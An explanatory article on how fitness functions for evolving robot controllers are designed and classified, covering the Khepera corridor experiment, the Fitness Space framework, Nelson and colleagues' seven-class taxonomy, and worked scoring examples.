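# Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics: how they are classified and designed

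## How robot controllers are evolved

In evolutionary robotics, researchers evolve robots rather than program them. They start with a population of random candidates, test each one on a task, score it, copy the better ones with small random changes, and repeat the process. They usually evolve the controller, the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands, though some groups also evolve the robot's body. The fitness function is the rule that turns a robot's performance into a score, and writing a good one is among the harder parts of the work.

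Alan Turing discussed evolutionary search and machine intelligence in 1950, and the neurophysiologist Valentino Braitenberg described the evolution of robots as a thought experiment in 1984. Experiments on real machines started in the early 1990s. Silva, Correia and Christensen (2016), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, trace them to groups at the University of Southern California, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, the University of Sussex and the Italian National Research Council. The Californian group evolved neural networks for a six-legged robot, and a person had to watch and score every trial.

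Most of the robots were small. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, surveyed the field with a focus on work with real machines, and more than half of that work used wheeled robots that steer by running their left and right wheels at different speeds. The most common was the Khepera, a disc about 5 cm across with infrared sensors around its rim. The usual legged robots were the Sony AIBO, which has four legs and 18 motorised joints, and machines that laboratories built from hobby servos, many of them hexapods (six-legged). The usual tasks were moving about without hitting anything, approaching a light (phototaxis) and walking. Walking differs from the other tasks because a legged robot has to cycle a dozen or more joints in a coordinated pattern before it gets anywhere, while a wheeled robot moves as soon as its motors turn on.

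### One run on a real robot

*Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent* (Floreano and Mondada, 1994) describes one of the founding experiments, run in Lausanne. The aim was to evolve a controller that would drive a Khepera robot around a ring-shaped corridor without crashing. The corridor measured about 80 by 50 cm, and its polystyrene walls were only 8 to 12 cm apart. A lightweight cable connected the robot to the workstation that ran the evolutionary program.

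The controller was a very small neural network with eight inputs, one for each infrared sensor, connected directly to two outputs, one for each wheel. The outputs also fed back into themselves and each other, so the robot's last movement could influence its next. The network's structure stayed fixed, and evolution changed only the connection strengths and the two output thresholds, which the program stored as a list of numbers. Researchers use terms from biology for these, calling the list the genotype and the working controller built from it the phenotype.

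The run began with 80 such lists, filled with random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The program loaded the first list into the network and let it drive the robot for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds each, or 24 seconds. This period, in which one controller runs the robot and earns a score, is called a trial. Before the next trial, the program drove the wheels at random speeds for five seconds so that one controller's final position would not give the next a good or bad start. At 29 seconds each, a generation of 80 controllers took about 39 minutes.

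During each trial the program computed a score from quantities that the robot could measure on itself:

Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

V is the average rotation speed of the two wheels, Δv is the difference between their signed speeds, and i is the reading of the most active infrared sensor, all scaled between 0 and 1. Fast wheels raise the first factor, straight driving raises the second, and distance from the walls raises the third. Because the factors are multiplied, a controller that scores zero on one of them, such as one that spins the robot on the spot at full speed, scores zero overall.

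The program then chose parents by roulette-wheel selection, in which a controller's chance of being chosen grows with its score, so good controllers tend to leave several copies and bad ones few or none. Crossover, with a probability of 0.1, cut two parents' lists at the same point and swapped the ends. Mutation, with a probability of 0.2, shifted a number by a random amount of up to 0.5 in either direction. The altered copies became the next generation, and the cycle repeated 100 times, for a total of about 8,000 trials and 65 hours of driving.

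In the first generation, most controllers spent their trial rotating in place. The best ones moved forward at about 2 mm per second, and whether they met a wall depended on where they happened to start. By about the 50th generation, the best controllers drove complete laps without touching anything. After that, only their speed improved, levelling off at 48 mm per second in open stretches, although the motors could reach 80. Floreano and Mondada attribute this limit to the 300-millisecond gap between sensor readings. At full speed, the robot would have travelled 24 mm between readings, with only a few centimetres to spare in the corridor. They repeated the experiment many times with similar results, and the best controllers also coped with new objects, new lighting and other Khepera robots.

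This run was of ordinary size. Nelson and colleagues found that much of the work used populations of 20 to 100 and that most tasks needed 20 to 300 generations, though a few experiments ran for thousands. A typical run therefore takes 400 to 30,000 trials.

### Simulation or hardware

Evolving controllers on physical robots can be slow, and Silva and colleagues put the longest of the early Lausanne runs at ten days of continuous operation. Many researchers therefore evolve controllers in simulation and move only the finished controller to a robot. A simulated robot does not wear out, break or drift out of calibration, and a computer can often run its trials much faster than real time. However, a controller that works in the simulator may fail on the real robot, a problem roboticists call the reality gap. According to the 2015 review *Evolutionary Robotics*, evolution is especially prone to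 this because the search is opportunistic and tends to find and exploit any quirk of the simulated physics that raises a controller's score.

Floreano and Mondada also objected that a faithful simulator is expensive and not always fast. A real camera delivers an image sooner than a computer of 1994 could calculate one, and months of specialist programming may cost more than a robot. The argument about speed has aged, since it depended on the computers of the time. The concern that controllers evolved in simulation may not work on real robots has lasted longer. Nelson and colleagues considered it largely answered by 2008, given the number of controllers that had been transferred successfully, and they note that adding noise to the simulation helps. They still did not regard simulation-only results as fully validated. A count of the 53 works in their tables gives 23 that evolved controllers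 on physical robots, 29 that evolved them in simulation and then transferred them at least partly, and one that stayed in simulation. Their survey favours real robots, so it understates how common pure simulation was.

Some groups evolved controllers both in simulation and on real robots. The Italian researchers started in simulation and, if performance dropped on the real robot, continued evolution there for a few more generations.

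### Why the score decides the outcome

Whatever the robot and wherever it runs, most fitness functions share one form. Nelson and colleagues write it as an average over the time steps of a trial:

F = (1/N) × [f(1) + f(2) + … + f(N)]

Here N is the number of time steps and f(t) is the robot's score at step t, calculated from whatever the designer chooses to measure, such as wheel speeds, sensor readings or distance travelled. In the Khepera experiment, f is the formula Φ and N is 80. Some functions do not fit this pattern because the designer checks only at the end whether the robot completed the task, or adds points only when a particular event occurs.

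F reduces all the behaviour in a trial to a single number, and selection uses only that number. Two controllers with the same score have the same chance of reproducing, even if a person watching would call one clever and the other useless. In the Khepera formula, for example, V measures how fast the wheels turn, which is not quite the same as how fast the robot moves. Without the last factor, which penalizes sensor activity, a robot pressed against a wall with its wheels slipping could score as well as one driving freely.

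Selection can also favour traits that are not in the fitness formula, as long as they affect the score. The formula scores forward and backward driving equally, and the Khepera's round body moves equally well in both directions. Yet in every run the robots soon settled on driving with the side that has six sensors in front, rather than the side that has two. Controllers that drove the other way got stuck in corners or failed to detect a wall beside them, so they scored badly and disappeared from the population within a few generations.

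Nelson and colleagues observe that in attempts at complex tasks, the fitness function often limits the quality of the controllers. Scores rise and then level off in later generations because the function can no longer distinguish better controllers from worse ones, so selection can no longer favor the better ones.

### Landscapes, dead ends and false starts

Researchers describe this search using a fitness landscape, an idea borrowed from biology. For a walking robot with only two adjustable numbers, stride length and step rate, the landscape is a map with one number along each direction, and the height at each point is the score that gait earns. Evolution explores the landscape like a crowd of climbers who can feel the ground near their feet but cannot see the summit. Each further number in the genotype adds a dimension. The Khepera's landscape had at least 18, from its 16 sensor connections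 and two thresholds, not counting the feedback links.

The fitness landscape that an algorithm searches differs from the fitness function. Floreano and Mondada plotted their function against the speeds of the robot's two wheels and got a simple surface with two equal peaks, one for each direction of travel. They warned that their algorithm was climbing a different surface, which ran over the network's connection strengths and was also shaped by the corridor and the robot's body. A simple function can therefore produce a very rugged landscape. Nelson and colleagues write that landscapes in evolutionary robotics are generally extremely rugged, may change during the run, and are hard to analyze because a network must be run to find out whether it is any good. They add that attempts to smooth the landscape often build in the designer's own idea of the solution.

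A local optimum is a controller that scores higher than all similar controllers but is not the best possible. Evolution can get stuck there because every small change lowers the score. For example, if a legged robot is scored by distance covered, an early controller might lunge forward and fall after half a metre. A slightly weaker lunge covers less ground, and so does a lunge that includes the beginning of a step. A steady walk would go much further, but it needs several joints to change together, and each change alone lowers the score.

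A fitness function is deceptive when the score rises along a path that leads away from the solution. The standard example is a robot in a maze that scores higher the nearer it finishes to the exit. If a dead end lies just behind the exit wall, the function rewards driving into it. The real route may start in the opposite direction, and controllers that try it lose points. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) attributes this problem to scoring progress towards a goal at all, and argues that existing remedies reduce the problem but do not remove it. The paper's alternative rewards controllers for behaving differently from earlier ones, regardless of how close they come to the goal. Many designers would answer that the distance measure was a bad one for that maze, and that a score based on the length of the open route would not be deceptive. This is a fair answer, but such a score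 requires the designer to know the route.

The bootstrap problem arises at the start of a run. Nelson and colleagues illustrate it with a foraging robot that has to find objects, pick them up and carry them to a nest, and whose score is the number of objects in the nest when the trial ends. This function is not misleading, but a random controller has almost no chance of delivering anything, so the whole first generation scores zero, selection picks parents at random, and evolution fails to start. The Khepera run avoided this because its formula gave a robot moving at 2 mm per second a slightly higher score than one spinning in place, which was enough for evolution to start. The most common way around the problem is to evolve in stages, from an easier version of the task to the full one.

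### Harder behaviour from less knowledge

These difficulties create a trade-off for the designer. Rewarding many small steps gets evolution started, but the designer has to know the steps. If the score rewards only the finished task, the method is left open, but the search may never start or may stall early. *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics* attributes premature convergence, in which a population settles too soon on one mediocre solution, partly to the field's preference for scoring only the achievement of the task.

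The preference for fitness functions that contain little designer knowledge persists because, according to Nelson and colleagues, the field hopes to evolve robots that can handle situations their designers did not foresee, or do tasks that people do not understand well enough to program. A fitness function that already specifies the solution cannot help with either. Nelson and colleagues therefore would not count halving the computing time needed to evolve a light-approaching robot as a real advance, but they would count evolving the same behaviour from much less designer knowledge. By that standard, the field had made little progress by 2008. The most complex behaviours it had evolved combined three or four simpler ones, and many experiments on mere obstacle avoidance used elaborate functions that steered evolution towards a solution the designer already had in mind.

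Nelson and colleagues sorted fitness functions into seven classes by how much designer knowledge each one contains. They could not rank the functions by success rate, because researchers seldom publish their failures and nearly every experiment in the survey worked. They also could not compare scores directly, because each laboratory chose its own task and arena. Their ranking sometimes differs from the experimenters' own impressions. Floreano and Mondada described their part in the Khepera run as rather small, limited to a survival criterion and the outline of a network. Nelson and colleagues put essentially the same formula, from the pair's later 1996 paper, in the class with the second-highest level of designer knowledge, because it rewards particular wheel speeds and sensor readings and never measures whether the robot got anywhere.

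## Three ways in which fitness functions differ

Nelson and colleagues rank fitness functions on a single scale, by how much the designer already knew. An older framework, Fitness Space, places every fitness function along three axes. Floreano and Urzelai proposed it in 2000 in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*. They saw no way to start from a desired behaviour and derive a function that would produce it. Designers wrote a function from experience, tried it, and added constraints when the robots did something else. In a companion paper, *Evolutionary Robots* (2000), Floreano and Urzelai complained that everyone in the field had their own fitness recipes and nobody compared results.

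Fitness Space is a vocabulary for comparing fitness functions and for choosing between them once the designer knows what the experiment is for, but it does not provide a procedure for designing them. Despite its name, it has little to do with the fitness landscape, because it compares whole functions rather than the controllers that one function scores.

### The three axes

The functional–behavioural axis runs from scoring the causes of a behaviour to scoring its effects. For a walking robot, a purely functional score rewards the leg-control signals for oscillating at the frequency and amplitude that the designer expects to produce walking. Lewis, Fagg and Solidum scored the early stages of their hexapod experiment this way. A purely behavioural score measures how far the robot travelled. Floreano and Urzelai point out that a functional score gives the closest match between the gait the designer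 had in mind and the gait that evolves, but it takes no account of the body. If a wheeled robot starts to veer because a wheel has worn down, its control signals still match the designer's target, so the functional score does not change. A behavioural score would fall, and evolution would compensate for the worn wheel. However, a behavioural score may also produce something the designer did not expect, such as a robot that crawls instead of walking.

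Nelson and colleagues use "behavioural" in nearly the opposite sense to the one here, for terms that reward useful reflexes. *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks* (2015) gives the example of awarding extra points for turning when the front sensors detect something.

The external–internal axis describes whether the robot can measure the quantities in its fitness function. Battery level and sensor readings are internal. The exact distance to an obstacle is external, because wheel counts and proximity sensors estimate it too unreliably. The distinction has no practical effect in a simulator, where the program has access to every variable. On a real robot, measuring an external quantity requires a tracking camera or a positioning system, so Floreano and Urzelai advise against external terms for anyone who plans to start in simulation and continue on hardware.

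The explicit–implicit axis concerns how many constraints the designer imposes, which the number of terms in the function roughly indicates. In simulated ecosystems at the implicit end, a creature reproduces once its energy passes a threshold, and nobody lists desirable traits. A more explicit function might add up the food a creature gathers, the distance it keeps from predators and its ability to recognise its own kind. For each extra term, the designer must decide how much weight to give it and whether to add or multiply it. Extra terms can also create local optima or cause the bootstrap problem.

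Floreano and Urzelai label the corner for functional, external and explicit fitness functions "conventional optimization" and the opposite corner "autonomous self-organization". Floreano and Mattiussi use the plainer labels "engineering" and "biology" in *Evolution of Neurocontrollers*, the slides that accompany their textbook.

### Two imaginary walking robots

To show how the axes work, Floreano and Urzelai made up two fitness functions for a legged robot:

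f1 = 2a + b × d

f2 = c + d

They classified the four terms as follows.

| Term | What it measures | Functional or behavioural | Internal or external |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | oscillation frequency of the leg controller | functional | internal |
| b | distance covered | behavioural | external |
| c | state of the motors | behavioural | internal |
| d | bump sensor under the belly | behavioural | internal |

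f1 is the more functional of the two, because its heaviest term rewards a leg rhythm that the designer chose in advance. It is more external, because someone has to measure the distance. It is also more explicit, with three measured quantities and a weight against two quantities and no weight. So f1 lies nearer the engineering corner on all three axes.

Floreano and Urzelai predict that f1 may produce an efficient gait of a particular kind if the designer chose the rhythm well. It may also need a larger population and more generations, because so many constraints make high fitness hard to reach. They predict that f2 could produce robots that "dance", moving their legs without covering much ground.

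Suppose that every term runs from 0 to 1, with c at 1 when the motors draw full current and d at 1 when the belly stays off the floor. A robot that walks the full distance in the prescribed rhythm, with its motors working hard, scores 3 on f1 and 2 on f2. A robot that marches on the spot in the same rhythm scores 2 on both, because b is zero and no term in f2 depends on the robot travelling. Selection under f1 therefore favours the walking robot, by a third of its score, while selection under f2 cannot distinguish the two. If the walking robot moves economically, f2 may even favour the marching one, because the walking robot then sends less current to its motors and loses points on c.

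f2 has the advantage of needing no extra equipment and no knowledge of how the robot's legs produce movement, so a laboratory could use it unchanged on many different machines. However, nobody evolved robots with either function. The table's label for c is also doubtful, because Floreano and Urzelai explain c as the quantity of current sent to the motors, which by their own definition is a cause of behaviour and not an effect. Calling c functional would move f2 towards the middle of the functional-behavioural axis, though f1 would still be more functional because it gives double weight to rhythm.

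### The light-switching experiment

For their own robots, Floreano and Urzelai used a simpler rule than either of these. A Khepera with a small camera drove around a rectangular arena. On one side was a lamp over a grey patch of floor, and the lamp was off. On the opposite side was a black patch, with a black stripe on the wall above it, and driving over the black patch switched the lamp on. Each trial lasted 500 cycles of 100 milliseconds, or 50 seconds, and started with the lamp off and the robot at a random position and heading. The score was:

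F = (cycles spent on the grey patch while the lamp is on) / 500

To score, a robot has to find the switch, cross it and reach the lamp, but the function counts only the time it then spends there. A robot that finds the switch but does not reach the lamp scores 0, the same as one that never moves. No robot can score 1, because driving takes time. One that needs 15 seconds to reach the lit patch can score at most 0.7. A sensor under the robot read the colour of the floor for scoring, but the neural network did not receive that reading, so the robot had to steer by its camera and its proximity and light sensors.

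A function this simple can lead to the bootstrap problem, in which evolution never gets started. Whether it got started here depended on how the genotype described the network, which had 12 neurons and 144 connections. The conventional genotype listed a fixed strength for every connection, and the best robots scored about 0.5 after more than 100 generations. A shorter genotype gave all the connections into a neuron the same fixed strength, and the scores stayed at zero.

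Floreano and Urzelai advocated a third version, as short as the one that failed. It stored rules for changing the connections during a trial. The connections started each trial at small random strengths and adjusted every 100 milliseconds. These robots reached 0.6, or about 30 of the 50 seconds under the lamp, and matched the best conventional robots within about 40 generations. As a control, Floreano and Urzelai tried fixed strengths with added random noise, which reached only 0.1 to 0.2, so random change alone does not explain the gain. Each curve was an average of ten runs with a population of 100.

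The best robots with self-adjusting connections drove quickly and fairly straight to the switch, then headed for the lamp. The best robots with fixed connections looped around the arena for the whole trial, drawn somewhat towards the stripe and the lamp. The shape of the arena gave them a fair chance of crossing both patches. Over ten tests from different starting points, a self-adjusting robot averaged 0.50 and a looping one 0.30. The function discouraged looping only through the time it wasted.

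The experiment is good evidence that a one-term score can produce a sequence of actions without rewarding each step. It is weaker evidence about fitness functions in general, because Floreano and Urzelai varied only the encoding of the network and did not try a more explicit score on the same task.

### The argument for the behavioural, internal, implicit corner

Floreano and Urzelai place their light-switching score in the behavioural, internal and implicit corner, which they recommend for robots meant to work outside the laboratory. A robot in someone's home or in a minefield has to cope with surroundings that nobody foresaw, and it has no tracking camera overhead. Using only what the robot senses also forces the designer to give up assumptions that look natural to an outside observer, some of which may be beyond the robot's sensors or motors. They argue that robots evolved with explicit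 functions can hardly show unexpected abilities, because an observer has largely decided in advance what the robots will do. *Evolutionary Robotics*, the review by Silva and colleagues, reports that Stefano Nolfi and Floreano also preferred behavioural, internal and implicit functions in their 2000 textbook, because these restrict evolution less.

Floreano and Urzelai's best evidence comes from a contest between two evolving robots, a predator with a camera and a faster prey with short-range sensors. They note that Cliff and Miller had earlier run such a contest in simulation and scored both sides by the distance between them. The Lausanne group used the robots' onboard clocks instead. The prey scored higher the longer it avoided contact, and the predator scored higher the sooner it made contact. The group then repeated the runs in simulation and re-scored the best robots by distance. Almost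 all the best prey did equally well on both measures, but the predators did very badly on distance. Many did not chase the prey, since it was faster and chasing it would mostly have failed. They waited beside a wall or attacked only when the prey passed at a certain angle.

This is a good argument for scoring the catch rather than a guess about how to make one. It gives much less reason to prefer one measurer over another, because an outside observer with a stopwatch could have given the predators exactly the same scores, and the function would then have been external. Floreano and Urzelai partly concede this, noting that internal functions do not always constrain evolution less. They also only re-scored the existing predators on distance and did not evolve new ones on it, so the comparison does not show how well predators bred to stay close would have hunted.

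Surprising solutions also appear outside the recommended corner. Floreano and Urzelai's own example of evolution as an engineering tool is a Khepera robot with a gripper that evolved to pick up ping-pong balls, although its front sensors could not reliably tell a ball from a wall. The best robots drove backwards until they detected something, then turned on the spot to face it. Turning swept the object across several sensors, which gave the robots enough information to decide whether to grip it or drive on.

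### Problems with the axes

Floreano and Urzelai call the number of terms only "an approximate indicator" of explicitness, and it is a poor one. A function consisting only of *a*, the prescribed leg rhythm, would count as highly implicit because it has a single term, although it specifies how the robot must move its legs. The distance score for predators also has a single term, but it relies on the strong and mistaken assumption that a good hunter stays close to its prey.

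Experts classify even the best-known fitness function differently. The Khepera corridor formula has three factors, for speed, straight driving and distance from walls. Vito Trianni, a specialist in groups of robots, calls it "behavioural, internal and implicit" in his lecture slides, *Evolutionary Robotics*. Judged by its number of terms, it is more explicit than the light-switching score. Silva and colleagues, in a separate work also titled *Evolutionary Robotics*, give the speed of a robot's wheel as their example of a functional measure, and two of the formula's three factors are of this kind. The disagreement comes partly from the definition of "implicit". Trianni treats a function as implicit if it measures how fully the robot achieves its goal, and if the goal is to drive fast without hitting anything, the formula comes close to measuring that. Anyone who thinks the goal is to get around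 the corridor will call it explicit.

A function can also change position while its formula stays the same. Floreano and Urzelai took controllers that they had evolved in simulation for the Khepera and tested them on the Koala, a larger robot with six wheels. The light-switching score still rewarded time near the lit lamp. But on the Koala, an external laser positioning system supplied the robot's location, both to switch the lamp and to compute the score, so an internal score had become an external one. (The controllers with self-adjusting connections coped with the new body, averaging 0.32 over ten tests in the example they show, against 0.07 for fixed connections.)

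Purely internal fitness functions are hard to use with groups of robots. For example, a function that scores robots on gathering together might count the clusters they form, but no single robot can see that number. Trianni's slides therefore recommend behavioural, external and implicit functions for groups and limit purely internal measures to single robots.

The axes also only rank functions. Floreano and Urzelai compare this to testing the hardness of minerals by scratching one with another, which shows which is softer but not by how much. Floreano and Urzelai could place f1 nearer the engineering corner than f2 because all three axes agreed. The framework cannot rank f2 against plain distance covered, the obvious score for a walking robot. Distance is external, which puts it further from the recommended corner, but it has one term where f2 has two, which puts it nearer. The framework also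 doesn't show that f2, which ranks better on the internal axis, is the one likely to produce dancers. Floreano and Urzelai limit even the rankings to experiments that are alike in everything else, including sensors, environment, task and controller, and experiments from two laboratories rarely are.

### Two robots and a patch of food

Researchers still use the explicit–implicit distinction, though they do not always apply it by counting terms. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) takes the distinction from Nolfi and Floreano's book and defines explicit functions as rewarding particular aspects of behaviour and implicit ones as measuring only the outcome. The study evolved controllers for two simulated e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots common in teaching, in a one-metre-square arena. The arena contained a circular food patch with a radius of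 10 cm, which a robot could detect only while on top of it. Each robot could also emit a signal with no content, whose direction and strength the other robot sensed.

The score was the fraction of a 60-second trial that each robot spent on the food, averaged over both robots and six trials. It did not reward signalling or approaching the food or the partner. Montes-Gonzalez argues that a bonus for signalling would have made the signal part of the objective, so nobody could tell whether it had evolved or the designer had imposed it. The designer still used prior knowledge by giving both robots the same genotype and a shared score, which earlier studies had found to favour communication.

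Three runs of 150 generations produced different strategies but almost the same scores, 0.59, 0.57 and 0.60. In one, the robots signalled during 96% of their time on the food and 1% of their time off it, so the signal meant that the sender had found food. In another, they never signalled, and each searched alone. In the third, they signalled almost constantly while off the food and less often on it, which let the partner use the signal as a beacon. Silencing the signal cut the food-signalling pair's score from 0.59 to 0.46 but did not change the silent pair's score.

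In a separate run, Montes-Gonzalez gave the robots a compass that pointed to the food. With the same fitness function, the score rose to 0.93 and signalling disappeared by generation 90. Adding ready-made reflexes for exploring and avoiding obstacles lowered the score to an average of 0.36 over three runs, even though evolution could adjust the reflexes' priorities. The avoidance reflex treated the partner as an obstacle just when both robots needed to share the patch, and the reflexes interrupted the search strategies that the network had evolved.

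On Floreano and Urzelai's axes, this score is behavioural and implicit, but only partly internal. A robot could use its floor sensors to time its own stay on the food, but calculating the average requires the counts from both robots. The study did not include a version with a signalling bonus, so it cannot show that an outcome-only score works better than an explicit one. Three runs per condition are also too few to estimate how often each strategy evolves.

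The three strategies tied in the small arena, but they also differed in how well they worked in a larger one. When Montes-Gonzalez moved the best robots to an arena 1.5 metres across, with trials of 90 seconds, the pair that signalled from the food lost 5% of its score, the beacon pair 23% and the silent pair 36%. Selection in the small arena had not favoured the strategy that would hold up best. In three new runs evolved in the large arena from the start, signalling from the food scored 0.55, silence 0.39 and the beacon 0.23.

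## Seven classes ranked by how much the designer already knows

Nelson and colleagues classify fitness functions by a single criterion, how much the designer already knew about the solution, whereas Fitness Space uses three criteria. They reason that evolution must have found whatever the designer did not supply, so this criterion indicates how much the robots learned. They accept that designers also put knowledge into the sensors, the arena and the starting positions, but consider it most explicit in the fitness function. The table shows how many of the survey's 53 works fall into each of the seven classes.

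| Class | What earns the score | Designer's prior knowledge | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | matching a set of known correct responses | very high | none listed |
| Behavioural | how the robot acts | high | 10 |
| Functional incremental | an easy skill first, then harder ones | moderate to high | 5 |
| Tailored | partial or full completion, often with behavioural terms | moderate | 24 |
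| Environmental incremental | the same task in harder and harder surroundings | moderate | 2 |
| Competitive | results against other evolving robots | very low to moderate | 2 |
| Aggregate | only whether, or how far, the robot completed the task | very low | 10 |

Training data fitness needs a list of situations with the right response to each. Researchers often get one by recording a person steering the robot, and the best controller is the one that copies the recording most closely. Nelson and colleagues include the class only for completeness. A robot trained this way cannot find a solution that is not in the data, and anyone who knows the right response to every situation could write the controller by hand. Nelson and colleagues place clicker training close to this class. In clicker training, a person watches each attempt and marks it good or bad. The trainer needs no formula, but still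 judges by their own idea of how to do the task.

In the two incremental classes, the designer changes the fitness function or the environment during the run. In the competitive class, the designer sets evolving robots against each other. These three classes describe how a fitness function is used, and the function in use at any moment can usually still be called behavioural, tailored or aggregate.

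### Approaching a light, scored in three ways

A behavioural term measures how the robot acts, and an aggregate term measures what it has accomplished, by whatever means. A behavioural fitness function has only behavioural terms, while an aggregate function measures only the finished task. A tailored function rewards partial or full completion of the task and may also include behavioural terms.

Suppose a robot has 30 seconds to reach a lamp. Two measurements are enough to write all three kinds of function:

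A = 1 if the robot reaches the lamp, otherwise 0

P = the share of the trial that the robot spends facing the lamp with both wheels driving forward

Behavioural: F = P

Tailored: F = A + 0.5 × P

Aggregate: F = A

Nelson and colleagues' own example of a tailored function rewards a robot for arriving at the light and for pointing towards it. The weight of 0.5 and the condition about the wheels are illustrative.

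In an empty room the three functions agree, because the best thing to do is turn to the lamp and drive. They disagree if a low wall blocks the way without hiding the lamp:

| Robot | P | A | Behavioural score | Tailored score | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at the lamp and pushes against the wall | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Goes round the wall to the lamp | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1 |
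| Wanders, facing the lamp now and then | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |

The behavioural function selects the stuck robot for breeding because it rewards facing the lamp. The designer guessed that this would help robots reach the lamp, but the guess is wrong for this room. The aggregate function selects the right robot, but if no robot in the first generation gets round the wall, it scores them all 0, which is the bootstrap problem. The tailored function also selects the right robot, and it can distinguish the stuck robot from the wandering one before any robot has reached the lamp.

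This works only while the weight on P is small. If the designer had multiplied P by 2, the stuck robot would have scored 2 and the successful one 1.8. The order flips at a weight of about 1.67, which depends on how long the detour takes, and the designer may not know that in advance.

Many tailored functions reward closeness to the goal instead. *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks* gives distance to the light as its example of the class. Nelson and colleagues point out that such a term relies on the assumption that closer is better, which is false in a maze with a dead end just behind the exit wall. In practice the assumption can be harmless. Parker and Georgescu, in work the survey describes, scored a LEGO robot on its final distance from a light in an arena where many obstacles hid the light from view. After 350 generations in simulation, the best program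 found the light in all 15 tests on the real robot.

The designer also has to decide how much partial progress is worth. If d is the final distance as a fraction of the starting distance, three of the surveyed groups used, up to a constant:

- 1 − d² (Parker and Georgescu, approaching a light)
- 1 − d (Hoffmann and Pfister, reaching a goal without a collision)
- (1 − d)² (Ishiguro and colleagues, pushing a peg to a light)

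A robot that covers half the distance scores 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 of the maximum fitness, depending on the formula. The first formula mostly rewards setting off in the right direction, and the last mostly rewards finishing. The survey puts all three in the same class, "tailored".

### What each factor of the Khepera formula prevents

Behavioural functions differ in how closely they prescribe the solution. At the strict end, Jakobi evolved an eight-legged robot with a function that had a separate rule for each situation. It rewarded going forward when nothing was near, turning when a side sensor detected an object, and backing up when the bumper touched something. Nelson and colleagues call this programming the robot "in a roundabout way". (Their transcription seems to have the turning rules reversed, since as printed it rewards turning towards the obstacle.)

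The function that Floreano and Mondada used in their corridor is looser. It rewards features of good driving and never specifies which way to turn:

Φ = V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − i)

Each output of the network sets the speed and direction of one wheel. An output of 0 is full speed one way, 0.5 is a stop and 1 is full speed the other way. Δv can be read as the gap between the two outputs, which is 0 for straight driving and 1 for spinning on the spot at full speed. V measures wheel speed regardless of direction, and i is the strongest proximity reading. The table uses made-up but plausible readings, and its last column leaves out one factor for each degenerate case.

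| Behaviour | V | Δv | i | Φ | Φ without the blocking factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still on open floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (no speed factor) |
| Spinning on open floor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (no straightness factor) |
| Pushing against a wall, wheels slipping | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (no proximity factor) |
| Scraping along a wall | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.6 (no proximity factor) |
| Driving up the middle of the corridor | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.43 | |

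If any one factor is missing, a useless robot gets a perfect score and beats the robot that drives properly. Multiplying the factors also separates good robots from bad ones more clearly than averaging them. The motionless robot scores 0 and the good driver 0.43 when the three factors are multiplied, compared with 0.67 and 0.77 when they are averaged.

No real controller could score 1. Floreano and Mondada note that none of the factors can reach its maximum without lowering another. The corridor was also so narrow that some sensors were slightly active most of the time.

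The straightness factor discourages spinning. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada reported the corridor experiment again, then dropped this factor for a second task, using V × (1 − i). They warned that a robot could now do reasonably well by spinning in a place far from the walls, which confirms that V ignores the direction of the wheels. The survey writes V as the mean of the left and right motor speeds, which is misleading if the speeds are signed. The wheel speeds of a spinning robot would then average zero, so the speed factor alone would discourage spinning, and a robot driving backwards would get a negative score.

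In the same paper, the pair described the corridor function as "very precisely engineered", though two years earlier they had called their own part in the run rather small. They now saw little difference between writing the function and tuning the objective of a supervised learning algorithm, because the experimenter's choice determined what the robot did. Nelson and colleagues rate behavioural functions as high in prior knowledge for a similar reason.

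### Square root or square

Lund and Miglino (1996), in *From simulated to real robots*, evolved Khepera controllers mainly in a simulator to save time. According to Nelson and colleagues, they used almost the same formula but squared the speed difference where Floreano and Mondada took its root. Matellán and colleagues used the plain difference. The effect on the straightness factor is large. In this table the left wheel always runs forward at full speed:

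| Right wheel | Δv | 1 − √Δv | 1 − Δv | 1 − Δv² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% forward | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 92% forward | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| 50% forward | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| stopped | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 80% in reverse | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 100% in reverse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the wheel speeds differ by 0.04, a robot with wheels about 5 cm apart drives a gentle curve with a radius of about 60 cm. Using the square root of the difference lowers its score by a fifth, while using the square lowers it by about a six-hundredth. Selection with the square root therefore continues to favor straighter driving long after the robots look straight to an observer. With the square, a slight drift scores almost the same as a straight line.

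The square also penalizes a robot less for circling around one stopped wheel. This robot has V = 0.5, so on open floor it scores 0.375 with the square, the same as a robot driving straight at 37.5% of top speed. With the root it scores only 0.15.

The difference between the two versions in the table matters much less near the spinning end, where most of a first generation starts. When Δv is close to 1, the root factor is roughly half of (1 − Δv) and the square factor is roughly twice (1 − Δv), so the square factor is about four times the root factor. Under roulette-wheel selection, a robot's chance of being selected is its share of the total score, so multiplying every score by four doesn't change it. The choice of exponent should therefore matter mainly late in a run, when the robots are driving nearly straight.

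The limited results fit this. Lund and Miglino evolved 100 controllers for 200 generations in simulation and another 20 generations on the robot, and the best ones did the task reliably. Matellán's group had working controllers by the 60th generation on a real Khepera, and Floreano and Mondada had them by about the 50th. But the three groups used different controllers and procedures, and Matellán's group also divided the score by the number of rules to keep controllers short. The comparison therefore shows only that each version can work.

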